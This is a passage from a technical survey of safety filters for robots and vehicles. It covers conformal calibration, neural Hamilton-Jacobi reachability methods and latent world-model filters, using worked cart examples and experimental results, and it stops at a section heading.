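The theorem assumes 90% coverage from every fixed start state, but split conformal prediction guarantees 90% only on average over start states. The runs whose error exceeds the bound could therefore all begin at starts that passed the check. A simpler argument avoids this assumption. A run can be unsafe only if its start fails the check or its error exceeds the bound, so the probability that it is unsafe is at most the share of failing starts plus 10%. If all 2,000 tested starts pass, a run is safe with probability at least about 87%, where the bound on the share of failing starts holds with 95% confidence and the 10% is an average over calibration sets. The argument requires that the calibration runs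 use the finished controller and the same distribution of start states as later operation.

Ma and colleagues compared ReCORS with five other reinforcement learning methods on seven tasks. When the task was to balance a pole on a moving cart, they verified that the ReCORS controller would stay safe with high probability for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds. None of the other methods gave a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. On some drone tasks, other methods had equally long verified horizons, but only because their drones had learned to stay almost in place. In runs far longer than the verified horizon, the ReCORS controllers rarely violated a constraint.

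### A score that hardly depends on the controller

Engineers often have to collect data before the final controller exists. Huang and colleagues handle this by using a different score. They fit a linear model to 100 training trajectories, then use it to predict each calibration trajectory from its start state and the inputs the controller applied. The score is the largest prediction error along the trajectory, measured in standard deviations. For each step, they compute the set of states the model can reach from the permitted starts with the permitted inputs, then widen it by the calibrated error to get the reachable set. Because each score covers a whole trajectory, 59 calibration trajectories are enough for any horizon.

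Changing the controller alters the inputs, but the prediction takes the inputs into account. The error comes from noise, which has the same distribution under every controller, and from mistakes in the model. The researchers compared this score with two that use state positions directly, one measuring the distance from the model's reachable set and the other the distance from the average path. The test system had five state variables and ran for five steps. The table gives the percentage of test trajectories that stayed inside the sets at every step, with a target of 95%.

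| Test conditions | Prediction error | Distance from model's set | Distance from average path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as calibration | 100.00 | 98.2 | 97.7 |
| Starts at the corners of the permitted region | 99.98 | 62.1 | 73.8 |
| Feedback controller | 100.00 | 97.0 | 83.0 |
| Corner starts with an extreme constant input | 100.00 | 66.7 | 11.3 |

The high coverage under new controllers came with sets about six times the volume of the others at the last step, and it also depends on an accurate model. Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee for every controller only if a known number b limits how much the model's errors can add to the score, and they then widen the sets by 2b. They leave finding b from data to future work. In the cart example, no calibration run revealed the model's error about the slope near the wall, so this score would miss it too.

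### How much of the reachable set a sample reveals

A set that contains the next run with high probability can still leave out large parts of the region that the system can reach. If one run in a thousand slips on a wet patch and ends 5 m beyond all the others, a set without those runs still has 99.9% coverage. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026) measures the error by the Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from any point of either set to the nearest point of the other, which would be 5 m in this example. Rare states matter for a safety filter because a controller that repeatedly drives the system to the limit of what the filter allows can make them common.

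Recovering the whole set takes far more data. Let n be the number of state variables, L the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics and T the horizon. Let R be the radius of a ball with the same volume as the set of start states. Liu and colleagues prove that if the number N of independently sampled endpoints satisfies

N < (e^(LT)R/r)ⁿ · ln(1/(2δ))/2ⁿ⁺¹,

then every estimation method has, for some system in the class they study, a probability above δ of a Hausdorff error larger than r. With LT = 1, an accuracy of a tenth of R and δ = 5%, the threshold is about 210 samples for two state variables, 7.3 million for six and 4.6 × 10¹³ for twelve. Doubling the horizon multiplies the figure for six variables by about 400. A matching upper bound, apart from constants and a logarithm, shows how many samples suffice to come within r of every reachable point. It assumes that the set of start states has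 no thin spikes and that the sampling neglects no part of it. Conformal calibration can manage with 59 runs because it limits only how often a new run leaves the set, not how far away the run may end.

The lower bound applies to independent samples, so a method that searches for extreme endpoints might do better. Liu and colleagues tested such a search on simulated robot arms. According to the trends they fitted, halving the error with random sampling took about 12 times as many samples for an arm with two links and four state variables, and 65 times as many for an arm with four links and eight state variables. The search reduced these factors to about 7 and 23, but they still grew with the number of state variables.

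## Neural networks that approximate the reachability value function

A safety filter built on a value function can fail because the model of the machine is wrong or because the value function computed from that model is wrong. Residual bounds, Gaussian processes and calibration deal with the first error. The cart avoids the second because its value function has an exact formula, p − v²/12. For systems too large to solve on a grid, researchers train neural networks to approximate the value function V, and a network can assign a positive value to a state from which a crash is unavoidable, even if the model of the machine is perfect.

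### Training on the equation

Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, use the reachability equation itself as the training signal. Let V(s,τ) be the worst margin over the next τ seconds under the best control. It equals l(s) at τ = 0 and satisfies

min{ l − V, max over u of min over d of dV/dt } = 0,

where dV/dt includes the effect of τ running down. With a network in place of V, the left side is generally not zero, and its value is the equation error. In the loss that Park and Tu (2026), in *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, write out, this error is averaged over states and times drawn uniformly at random. Nobody has to supply correct values of V.

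The equation alone does not determine V, because the constant function V = −100 also satisfies it wherever the margin is above −100. DeepReach therefore also trains the network to match l at τ = 0. Training starts there and gradually extends to longer horizons. Later versions enforce the match exactly by writing V = l + τN, where N is the network. DeepReach networks use sine functions as activations, because the loss contains derivatives of V and the common piecewise linear networks represent derivatives poorly. Bansal and Tomlin applied the method to a collision problem with three vehicles and nine state variables, and to a narrow road passage with ten state variables.

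### Learning from transitions

Reinforcement learning needs only observed or simulated transitions from one state to the next, so it also works when nobody can write down the dynamics. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, connected it to reachability through a discounted Bellman equation. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, use it in the form

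V(s) = (1 − γ)l(s) + γ min{ l(s), max over a of V(f(s,a)) },

with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. If two functions differ by at most e, applying the right-hand side to both leaves a difference of at most γe. The recursion is therefore a contraction. It has exactly one solution, and repeated application converges to it from any starting point. An earlier discounted formulation by Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, already had this property.

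The discount also makes the solution too optimistic, because it mixes the present margin into the worst future one. If the cart's controller acts ten times a second and γ = 0.99, the discounted value at 12 m/s is positive at distances above 11.2 m, when it should be positive only above 12 m. A cart that brakes fully from 11.2 m still hits the wall at about 3 m/s. With γ = 0.999 the boundary is only 9 cm off, but each round of the recursion is only guaranteed to remove a thousandth of the remaining error. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that value iteration with small time steps converges to the solution of a discounted equation, so a finer time step does not remove the bias.

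In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024) list results with up to 112 state variables, most of them lidar readings. They add that someone still has to verify that the learned functions are valid solutions.

### A small average error and a wrong boundary

Neither training method controls the largest error in V. Errors matter most near the boundary of the safe set, where V is close to zero and even a small overestimate can certify an unsafe state. Far from the boundary, V can be off by a metre without changing sign.

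Suppose the cart's network also receives the payload as an input, although the payload does not affect the braking. The network has learned the correct p − v²/12 for 99% of payloads and p − v²/14.4 for the other 1%. The equation error for those rare payloads is v/6 in size, which averages 1 m/s over speeds from 0 to 12 m/s. Averaged over all payloads, it is only 0.01 m/s. Yet with one of the rare payloads, the network certifies a cart that is 10 m from the wall and moving at 12 m/s, and this cart hits the wall at 4.9 m/s even under full braking. The equation error adds up to 2 m over the two seconds needed to stop.

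A function can have an average equation error of exactly zero and still be the wrong solution. This can happen when the function has a fold and satisfies the equation on both sides of it. The fold has no volume, so random samples almost never land on it. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, prove that, without disturbances, a Lipschitz function that has the right values at τ = 0 and satisfies the equation almost everywhere is never below V, so any remaining error is on the unsafe side. Hofgard (2024), in *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, proves uniform convergence for DeepReach as the equation error vanishes over the whole domain, a limit that no finite training run reaches.

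Trained networks overestimate V at some states and underestimate it at others. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) compared DeepReach with accurate solutions of a pursuit game between two aircraft. The network overestimated V at 34% of states when the game was described by three variables and at 53% when it was described by six. *HJ-Gauss* (2026), another approximate solver, uses random sampling instead of a trained network. Its errors were largest near part of the boundary, where V is steepest.

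### Raising the level

One repair keeps the trained network unchanged and certifies only states with V ≥ δ for some positive δ. In 2024, Lin and Bansal proposed choosing δ from simulations, using scenario optimization and conformal calibration. Their method draws random states from the certified set, runs the learned controller from each and counts the failures. If the set is chosen beforehand and about 2,300 runs produce no failures, then at most 1% of the set leads to failure, with confidence 1 − 10⁻¹⁰. Scenario optimization extends this reasoning to sets where δ depends on the samples.

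The result is a statistical bound on the share of unsafe states and does not locate them. In the payload example, with distances up to 20 m and speeds up to 12 m/s drawn uniformly, about one certified state in 2,400 is unsafe. A test with 100,000 samples and a tolerance of 1% would therefore almost certainly accept the network without correction. Removing every unsafe state requires δ = 2 m, which moves the boundary at 12 m/s from 12 m to 14 m for every payload where the network was already correct.

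Tabbara and colleagues calibrate the level on the filter's own decisions. Their score is how much the network overestimates the value that its safe policy then achieves in simulation. They subtract the calibrated score from V before each decision. They acknowledge that this correction affects when the filter intervenes, so exchangeability may fail, and with it the guarantee for this step.

The experiment used five networks trained on a simulated highway overtaking task with ten state variables. Each filter was run 50 times with a permitted miss rate of 6%. Without a filter, 46% of runs ended in a violation, compared with 2% to 22% for filters that used a single network. The worst network also had the largest correction, which probably made its safe policy take over in states that were rare in its training. An ensemble that always followed the network with the highest corrected value had violations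 in 4% of runs, compared with an average of 8% for its members and 2% for the best one.

Testing the finished filter in a final round of runs avoids the problem of changed behaviour. If k of N independent runs fail, the standard lower confidence limit on the safety probability is a quantile of the Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. The ensemble was safe in 48 of 50 runs, so its safety probability is at least 88%, with 95% confidence, for starting states drawn from the same distribution.

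### Pushing the error to the safe side

Another repair is to train the network to learn a subsolution of the reachability equation instead of the value function. A smooth function W is a subsolution if it never exceeds the margin l and, at every state, some control keeps W from falling under the worst disturbance. If W is nonnegative at the start and the controller keeps it from falling, the margin also stays nonnegative, because it is never less than W. Every state where W is nonnegative is therefore safe, although W may be negative at other safe states.

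ConDR (Conservative DeepReach) satisfies the first condition by construction, setting W = l − τ·softplus(N), since softplus is always positive. For the second, the loss adds a penalty wherever the best achievable dW/dt is below a small positive number ε. Another term keeps the network from classifying every state as unsafe, as it did in one test without that term.

Givens and colleagues prove that the exact solution of this stricter problem lies between V − ετ and V. The trained network only approximates that solution, so the proof does not cover it directly. If the network violates the original inequality by at most δ at every state and time, then its output W is at most V + δT, where T is the horizon. Certifying only states where W exceeds δT therefore restores the guarantee. In the payload example, δ is 2 m/s, so a two-second horizon gives a correction of 4 m, twice the actual error.

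Establishing the bound at every state and time is again difficult. Givens and colleagues drew 200,000 random points and set δ just above the 99th percentile of the violations. With 99.9% confidence, this δ covers 99% of the sampled region, so they call the result a shifted set and not a formal certificate.

In the six-variable aircraft game, ConDR classified 0.06% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 1.2% for DeepReach. In the three-variable game, with starts known to be safe and a pursuer that always steered toward the other aircraft, the collision rate fell from 4.6% with DeepReach to zero with ConDR. But in the six-variable game, when the pursuer followed a learned strategy, 7.8% of runs from safe starts still ended in a collision with ConDR, compared with 9.8% with DeepReach. The filter takes its emergency action from the gradient of W, so getting the sign of W right is probably not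 enough when the gradient is wrong.

The margin ε also compensates for some error in the model. When the researchers made the pursuer faster and the other aircraft slower than in the filter's model, collisions remained about as frequent until the relative change in speed roughly equalled ε.

Jang and Xiao train subsolutions for obstacles that the robot meets only after training. They cap the margin at a constant c, which does not change the safe set. With this cap, an obstacle cannot affect the value if its distance from the robot exceeds c plus the farthest the robot can travel within the horizon. For a robot with a top speed of 12 m/s, a horizon of two seconds and c = 1 m, that distance is 25 m. The network therefore needs only nearby obstacles as input and does not have to be retrained for a new scene. During training, Jang and Xiao search for arrangements of up to six obstacles that violate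 the inequality and add them to the training examples. Collisions in simulation were close to zero, but they treat the subsolution theorem as a target and do not claim that the trained network satisfies its conditions.

### Checking every state

For small networks, software can check the inequality everywhere. *GUARDIAN* (2026) describes verification tools that enclose a network's output between two linear functions over a box of inputs. If the lower function satisfies the inequality throughout the box, so does the network. Otherwise, the software splits the box and repeats the check on each part.

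The check succeeds more easily if the candidate has some slack. One such candidate for the cart is W = p − v²/11, which requires a distance of 13.1 m at 12 m/s. Under full braking, dW/dt = −v + 12v/11. For speeds between a and b, the simplest lower bound is −b + 12a/11, which is nonnegative if b is at most 12a/11. Twenty-nine such intervals cover all speeds from 1 to 12 m/s. For the exact value function, the same bound is a − b, which is negative for any interval, however narrow. If each of six state variables needed 29 intervals, the software would have to check almost 600 million boxes.

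Mixed-integer programming is an alternative for networks built from ReLU units, which output either zero or their input. Each unit gets a yes-or-no variable, and a solver searches for a state that violates the inequality. If the solver proves that there is none, the certificate is valid throughout the region. The number of on-off patterns can double with every unit, so the method suits only small networks. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) builds on a procedure that alternates a fast search for counterexamples with retraining and occasionally attempts such a proof. A successful proof applies to the neural model of the dynamics, so a guarantee for the real machine also requires a bound on the model's error.

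A proven bound on the equation error can also limit how conservative the result is. In a related problem with random noise, *Certified Approximation of Probabilistic Reachable Sets via Parabolic Hamilton--Jacobi--Isaacs Equations* (2026) shows that if the equation error of a learned lower bound L is between 0 and r everywhere, the exact solution of the equation lies between L and L + rτ.

### A contraction without a discount

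Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, keep the stable training of the discounted recursion without its bias. They divide the horizon into time slices and work backward from the end. If V⁺ is the finished slice one time step later, the current slice solves

V(s) = min{ l(s), (1 − β)V⁺(s) + β max over u of V(s + f(s,u)Δ) }.

Here Δ is a short time over which the state moves, and β is the time step divided by the sum of the time step and Δ. Because β is less than one, each slice has exactly one solution. Lee and colleagues prove that the exact solutions converge to the undiscounted V as the time step and Δ both go to zero.

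The paper cites a general bound for the networks that approximate the slices. If each update is wrong by at most e at every state and the chosen actions are optimal for the current values, the resulting policy's value on that slice is eventually off by at most 2βe/(1 − β)². With e = 0.1 m, the bound is 0.4 m for β = 0.5 but 18 m for β = 0.9, and shortening Δ with the other parameters fixed raises β. The bound also requires the largest error over all states, which regression on samples does not provide, so the experiments measure success rates.

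They also show that a volume can be misleading. One test system has 40 state variables and a known solution. Lee and colleagues compared its predicted and true boundaries on 100 two-dimensional slices through the state space. MPC-DeepReach adds training values from simulated planning, and Steer2Reach is Park and Tu's method.

| Method | Certified states that failed | Slices with the wrong number of boundary curves |
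|---|---|---|
| DeepReach | 6.60% | 58% |
| MPC-DeepReach | 0.25% | 72% |
| Steer2Reach | 2.53% | 62% |
| Contract2Reach | 3.04% | 27% |

MPC-DeepReach had by far the fewest failures among random certified states, but it predicted no boundary on 9% of the slices. These slices fill almost none of the 40-dimensional space, so tests from random starting states rarely reveal the error.

### Eighty state variables and a racing car

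*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) handles the largest systems so far. Its solver does not need the gradient of V. When the dynamics are linear in the input and V is smooth, the best emergency action in continuous time sets each input to one of its limits. The solver therefore compares V at the next state for the upper and lower limit of each input, keeps the better one and trains a policy network to imitate these choices. It does the same for the disturbance but keeps the worse limit. It trains separate networks for successive windows of the horizon, starting from the end, and corrects each window's values against simulated runs before freezing that window.

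On a system with 80 state variables, the network classified 2.1% of unsafe states as safe, about the same as MPC-DeepReach. The exact solution is known because this system splits into simpler parts, so a system with 80 tightly coupled variables could be much harder.

The methods differed more clearly on the narrow passage problem, which has ten state variables and a horizon of eight seconds. Starting from typical traffic situations, the new controller brought both cars through safely in 99.7% of runs, compared with 2.5% and 3.5% for two competing methods. Feng and colleagues also applied Lin and Bansal's test with a tolerance of 1% and a confidence of 1 − 10⁻¹⁰. It certified all of these starting situations for the new solver and none for the others. Over the whole state space, the network classified 5.0% of states as safe, and the test certified 3.8%. These certificates are statistical bounds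 for randomly drawn starting states.

The network for a simulated racing car took more than 16,000 numbers as input, consisting of a 128-by-128-pixel map image centred on the car, the car's speed and a few other readings. The car has only a handful of state variables, so this shows that the method can handle large inputs, not that it solves a 16,000-dimensional game. The filtered car never crashed in 50 test runs of 40 seconds, on either familiar or new tracks. If the runs were independent, its crash rate is below 5.8% with 95% confidence. The unfiltered controller crashed in about half of its runs.

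After further training on smaller tracks, the filter drove a physical radio-controlled car for ten laps of an unfamiliar track without a collision, at an average speed of 1.07 m/s. Without the filter, the car collided three times in the first lap. A motion-capture system supplied the car's position and a laptop did the computing, with a total delay of about 50 ms. Ten laps are too few to establish a low failure rate.

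### Solving the grid again at every control step

For small systems, faster hardware can make the network unnecessary. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, wrote a grid solver for graphics processors that recomputes V while the robot moves, so the filter could account for a new wind estimate or obstacle. On a workstation, it solved the three-variable aircraft game 112 times a second with 51 points per axis, and a four-variable pursuit game 61 times a second with 31 points per axis. On an embedded computer of the kind a robot can carry, it solved them 35 and 19 times a second, respectively.

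Computation still grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 51 points per axis, the workstation solved the four-variable game only 4.5 times a second, and Weekly and Bayen recommend other methods for problems with more than four variables. With 31 points per axis, neighbouring points on a 20 m axis are 67 cm apart.

The underlying numerical method converges to V as the grid becomes finer, but a finite grid still produces some error. In the four-variable game, the solver's unsafe set was about 7% smaller than that of an established program, mostly because the two handled the edges of the grid differently. With matching settings, the difference fell below 1%. Weekly and Bayen advise treating a thin band along the boundary as uncertain. They ran the solver in a simulation that assigned drones to wildfires, but they leave testing it as a safety filter in the control loop to future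 work.

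## Safety filters on world models learned from images

The filters described so far require someone to write down the state variables and a margin function l. For a cart and a wall, this takes one line. For a robot arm that lifts an open bag of sweets, the state would have to describe the folds of the bag and the position of every sweet, and no simple formula gives the distance to a spill. However, anyone can see in a photograph whether sweets have spilled onto the table. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) builds a safety filter from such images. It computes reachability inside a world model, a neural network that compresses images and other sensor readings into a latent state and predicts how the robot's actions change that state.

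### Reachability inside a world model

The filter has four learned parts. The first, an encoder, turns the current image and the previous prediction into a latent state z. The second, a transition model, predicts the next latent state z′ from z and an action a. Both are trained on recorded images and actions, which can include successes, random movements and failures.

The third part is a classifier l(z), trained on images labeled safe or unsafe. Its loss is max(0, δ − l(z)) for a safe image and max(0, δ + l(z)) for an unsafe one, where δ is a positive constant. Training therefore pushes l above δ on safe images and below −δ on unsafe ones. The classifier l replaces the distance to the wall.

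The fourth part is a value function, which reinforcement learning fits to the discounted safety recursion. Without the discount, the recursion is

V(z) = min{ l(z), max over a of E[V(z′)] },

where E averages over the transition model's predictions. All training runs take place inside the world model, so the robot does not have to spill anything beyond what is already in the data. In a test with a simulated car, Nakamura and colleagues started each run from a recorded observation and stopped it after 25 steps, because longer runs drift toward latent states that match no real image. During operation, the robot follows its ordinary controller while V is positive and otherwise switches to the action with the highest predicted value.

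The labels mark only spills that have already happened. The recursion adds the earlier states from which every action leads to a spill, for example just after the arm has yanked the bag upward. In tests, the learned safety monitor reached an F1 score of 0.984, where 1 means no missed hazards and no false alarms. The filter reduced violations by 63.6% for a controller trained on demonstrations. On a real arm, it corrected a human operator's movements that would have spilled the sweets.

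Later filters are less tied to one task. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) gives the filter its constraint as a sentence, and *CrossSafe* (2026), by the same researchers, uses one filter for different robot bodies.

Nakamura and colleagues caution that even a perfectly solved recursion would only show that the robot does its best to avoid failure "in its representation of the world". The world model may predict wrongly, and the latent state may lack information that safety depends on.

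### True states with the same latent state

An encoder can map many true states to the same latent state z. These states form the fiber of z. A filter that uses only z and the proposed action makes the same decision for every state in the fiber. If the action is safe in one of these states and unsafe in another, the decision is wrong for at least one of them.

Suppose that a camera on the cart shows its distance and speed but not the slope of the floor, which adds a constant residual d between −1.5 and 1.5 m/s². With d as a third state variable, the distance left over after full braking is

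h = p − v²/(2(6 − d)).

At 12 m/s, the stopping distance ranges from 9.6 m to 16 m along a single fiber. A certificate based only on distance and speed must hold for the worst slope, so it can guarantee at most p − v²/9. The robust analysis found the same barrier for a residual of up to 1.5 m/s².

Sometimes no certificate exists at all. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, prove this with a system of two variables. A simple version is

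dx₁/dt = u and dx₂/dt = x₂, with true safety h = 1 − x₁ − x₂.

The encoder keeps only x₁. The variable x₂ might represent an overheating battery's temperature, which the camera cannot show. Suppose x₁ starts at zero and the input stays at zero. If x₂ also starts at zero, h stays at 1. If x₂ starts at 0.01, h is 1 − 0.01eᵗ, which becomes negative after 4.6 seconds and keeps falling. The latent state is zero throughout both runs, and the latent model predicts it without error. A monitor that uses only latent states and inputs can therefore never distinguish the two runs.

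The example depends on x₂ having no effect on the latent state, growing over time, and lowering h without limit as it grows. If x₂ affected the motion of x₁, an estimator could recover x₂ from that motion. If x₂ shrank over time, it could lower h only by a bounded amount. If h contained tanh(x₂) in place of x₂, that term could lower h by at most 1, so −x₁ would be a valid, though cautious, certificate.

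### Two margins between the latent state and the world

When a certificate does exist, its proof has to allow for errors in the latent dynamics and for differences in safety along each fiber. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives the allowance for errors in the dynamics. Let γ be the largest difference between the true rate of change of the latent state z and the model's prediction. Suppose φ is a barrier function of z whose gradient is at most L in size, and the controller enforces dφ/dt ≥ −αφ on the latent model. On the true system, the error can lower dφ/dt by up to Lγ, so the system stays in the set φ ≥ −Lγ/α, by the same argument as in input-to-state safety.

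Mootz and colleagues add the fiber defect. On each fiber, they pick a reference state and define D(z) as the largest amount by which h falls below its reference value at any reachable state on the fiber. For the cart with a level floor as reference, D is v²/9 − v²/12, or 4 m at 12 m/s. If φ never exceeds h at the reference states and D̄ is the largest defect, then

h ≥ φ(z) − D(z) ≥ −(Lγ/α + D̄)

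at all times, for a system that starts with φ ≥ −Lγ/α. With L = α = 1, γ = 0.5 and D̄ = 4, the theorem promises only that h stays above −4.5. To keep h itself nonnegative, engineers have to subtract the margins from φ and show that the controller can still enforce the barrier condition. As the cart's brakes showed, a barrier can lose that property when a margin is added.

The defect can be large even when the model error is small. For the hidden battery, γ is zero but D̄ is infinite. Mootz and colleagues also estimated both margins for encoders trained on images or readings of a pole balancing on a cart. Of the two, only the defect indicated which encoders gave a useful bound. For linear systems, they prove that under some further conditions a finite margin exists exactly when every hidden quantity that matters for safety either shows up in the latent motion or decays on its own.

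### How many safe actions the encoder costs

Calculating the fiber defect requires the true state, which robots that work from images do not record. Engineers usually have only recorded actions and their outcomes. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) therefore groups similar pairs of latent states and actions into cells. It defines overlap as the share of safe recordings whose cell also contains a hazard.

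Suppose that the cart's encoder reads a single photograph and keeps only the distance. Each recorded cart moves at 6 or 12 m/s and coasts for one second, and the recording counts as a hazard if full braking afterwards cannot prevent a crash. The slower cart needs 9 m for this and the faster one 24 m. The cells might then look like this:

| Distance to wall | Safe recordings | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
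| Below 9 m | 0 | 40 |
| 9 to 24 m | 60 | 60 |
| Above 24 m | 140 | 0 |

A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse the first two cells to catch all 100 hazards. It must therefore also refuse 60 of the 200 safe recordings, so the overlap is 30%. An encoder that also kept the speed would split the middle cell into a safe half and a dangerous half, and the overlap would be zero.

Overlap depends on the size of the cells, and a single rare hazard makes a whole cell count as overlap. A trained classifier can also distinguish cases within a cell, so a real filter may reject far fewer safe actions than one would expect from the overlap. The measure is most useful for comparing encoders on the same data.

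Mootz and colleagues compared three designs in a simulated maze, where a planner pushes a ball toward a goal. A randomly placed block is visible in the images but absent from the ball's position and speed readings. The first design adds a safety classifier to an ordinary world model. The second also uses the safety labels to train the world model itself. The third leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate encoder on the labels. The researchers calibrated all three filters to accept a hazard with probability at most 2%.

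| Design | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Hazards due to the block accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the world model | 96–97% | 30.2% | 15.3% | 39% |
| World model trained with labels | 94–96% | 31.8% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

They also built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same push was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter on the ordinary world model could not tell the scenes apart in any pair, while the filter with the separate encoder decided correctly in 86% of pairs. The ordinary filter still met its 2% target because most hazards came from the walls, but its miss rate for the block was high. This is another case where a bound holds on average but fails for one kind of situation.

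With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter, while wall contacts fell from 37% to 6% of episodes and block contacts from 11% to 1%. The other two filters kept wall contacts to 1% or less but often stopped the planner altogether. The comparison covers one maze and one world model. The calibration used random pushes, so its guarantee does not extend to the pushes that a planner chooses.

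### Hazards that the images do not show

A separate encoder can recover information that the world model discarded, but not information that was never in the images. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studied two forms of this problem on a real robot arm.

In an estimation gap, the observations do not show whether the system is currently in a failure state. In one experiment, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and the filter had to lift the pan before the wax exceeded 72°C. With both a colour and an infrared camera, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. With the colour camera alone, it failed to lift the pan in 85% of trials.

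A classifier can score high accuracy despite such a gap if most cases have the same label. A simple classifier on the colour images labelled 87% of cases correctly, but safe cases were much more common than unsafe ones. Kim and colleagues therefore estimated the mutual information between image and label, which is how much of the uncertainty about the label the image removes. They found 22% for colour images and 80% for infrared.

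Another world model was then trained to reconstruct infrared images from colour images, so the robot needed the infrared camera only during training. The new filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but at widely varying temperatures and often earlier than necessary. The extra training apparently taught the controller to lift the pan, but colour images still contained little information about when to do so.

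In a prediction gap, a failure is visible once it occurs, but the observations do not give enough warning. In one example, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The colour camera showed spilled rice clearly, but not whether the bottle was full. For more than half of the movements that caused a spill, the world model predicted a spill probability below 20%. With a touch sensor on the gripper, this happened in only one of 50 trials.

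Kim and colleagues used conformal prediction to lower the threshold at which the filter intervenes, aiming for a spill in at most 12% of trials with a full bottle. Spills then occurred in 14% of trials with each version, which is consistent with the target for 50 trials. With an empty bottle, when pouring was harmless, the filter with the touch sensor allowed 60% of the movements and the camera-only filter allowed 18%. Calibration had made the camera-only filter about as safe as the other by making it block most movements, including harmless ones.

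### Three signals of a wrong prediction

A latent state that contains all the necessary information is not enough if the transition model mispredicts how that state changes. Three methods try to detect these errors while the robot is running, each using a different signal.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) introduces UNISafe, which measures disagreement within an ensemble of prediction networks and counts disagreement above a calibrated threshold as a failure. UNISafe trains its value function to avoid latent states where this happens, and the filter intervenes when the disagreement is too high or the safety value is too low.

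*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) presents ACoFi, a filter that checks its value function for consistency. After each step, ACoFi compares the value the network assigned to the chosen action with a value recomputed from the next latent state. If the earlier value was too high, adaptive conformal inference makes the threshold for intervention stricter. Huriot and colleagues call the resulting guarantee "soft". In two simulated environments, ACoFi had fewer violations than a filter with a fixed threshold.

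In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) measure the prediction error at each step as the distance between the predicted latent state and the one that the encoder computes from the new image. Adaptive conformal inference turns recent errors into a radius, up to a fixed maximum. The filter then searches the ball of that radius around the next prediction for the latent state with the lowest V, and bases its decision on that value.

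For the cart, let the latent state be the distance in metres and the speed in metres per second. If the model predicts 20 m and 12 m/s, V is 8 m. The lowest value of V in the ball is about 5.7 m for a radius of 1 and about 0.7 m for a radius of 3. The filter therefore becomes stricter as the model's prediction errors grow and relaxes when they shrink.

An experiment with a simulated car shows how the other two signals can fail. Cao and Bansal trained the world model on 1,500 trajectories over normal ground, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The ensemble members had all been trained on the same data and made the same wrong prediction, so their disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car crashed. Across all the positions Cao and Bansal plotted, disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside.

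ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, because the value function and its recomputed target came from the same wrong model and were consistent with each other. The observed prediction error rose at once, and Cao and Bansal's filter steered the car away from the obstacle in time.

### Two robot arms and 480 hardware runs

In the next test, a simulated arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Under normal conditions, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures and about as many successes as the others. They then set the world model's time step off by a factor of two, or fed it images up to four steps old. Under these conditions, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it treated so many latent states as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled. Cao and Bansal's filter completed the most tasks, with far fewer failures than ACoFi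 or the original latent filter.

A real robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers replayed 20 successful and 20 failed recordings with each of four filters under each of three conditions, for a total of 480 runs. On ordinary recordings, all four filters prevented many of the failures. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, the original filter and ACoFi prevented hardly any failures, while the other two still worked well.

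In the third condition, the filters received images that were ten steps old, or two thirds of a second at 15 steps per second. Cao and Bansal's filter still prevented many failures, and the best of the others prevented half as many. A stale image looks ordinary, which is probably why the ensemble raised no alarm. But the images no longer matched the predicted effects of the arm's actions, so the prediction error stayed high.

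These runs replayed fixed commands, so they do not show whether a filter would have stalled a controller that reacts to the filter's interventions. Searching for the lowest value also more than doubled the computing time, to about 40 ms per step, within the 67 ms available.

Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method "is reactive and does not provide formal safety guarantees". Their theorem bounds only how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the settings of the hardware test, the error may exceed the radius in up to 56% of the steps of a ten-second run, and this bound holds with a probability of only 75%. The theorem also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may be false once the filter starts to intervene.

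A ball that contains the true latent state does not guarantee a correct decision either, because V comes from the faulty model. The error is a difference between latent states, so it would stay at zero while the hidden battery overheated.

### The premises of a guarantee from pixels

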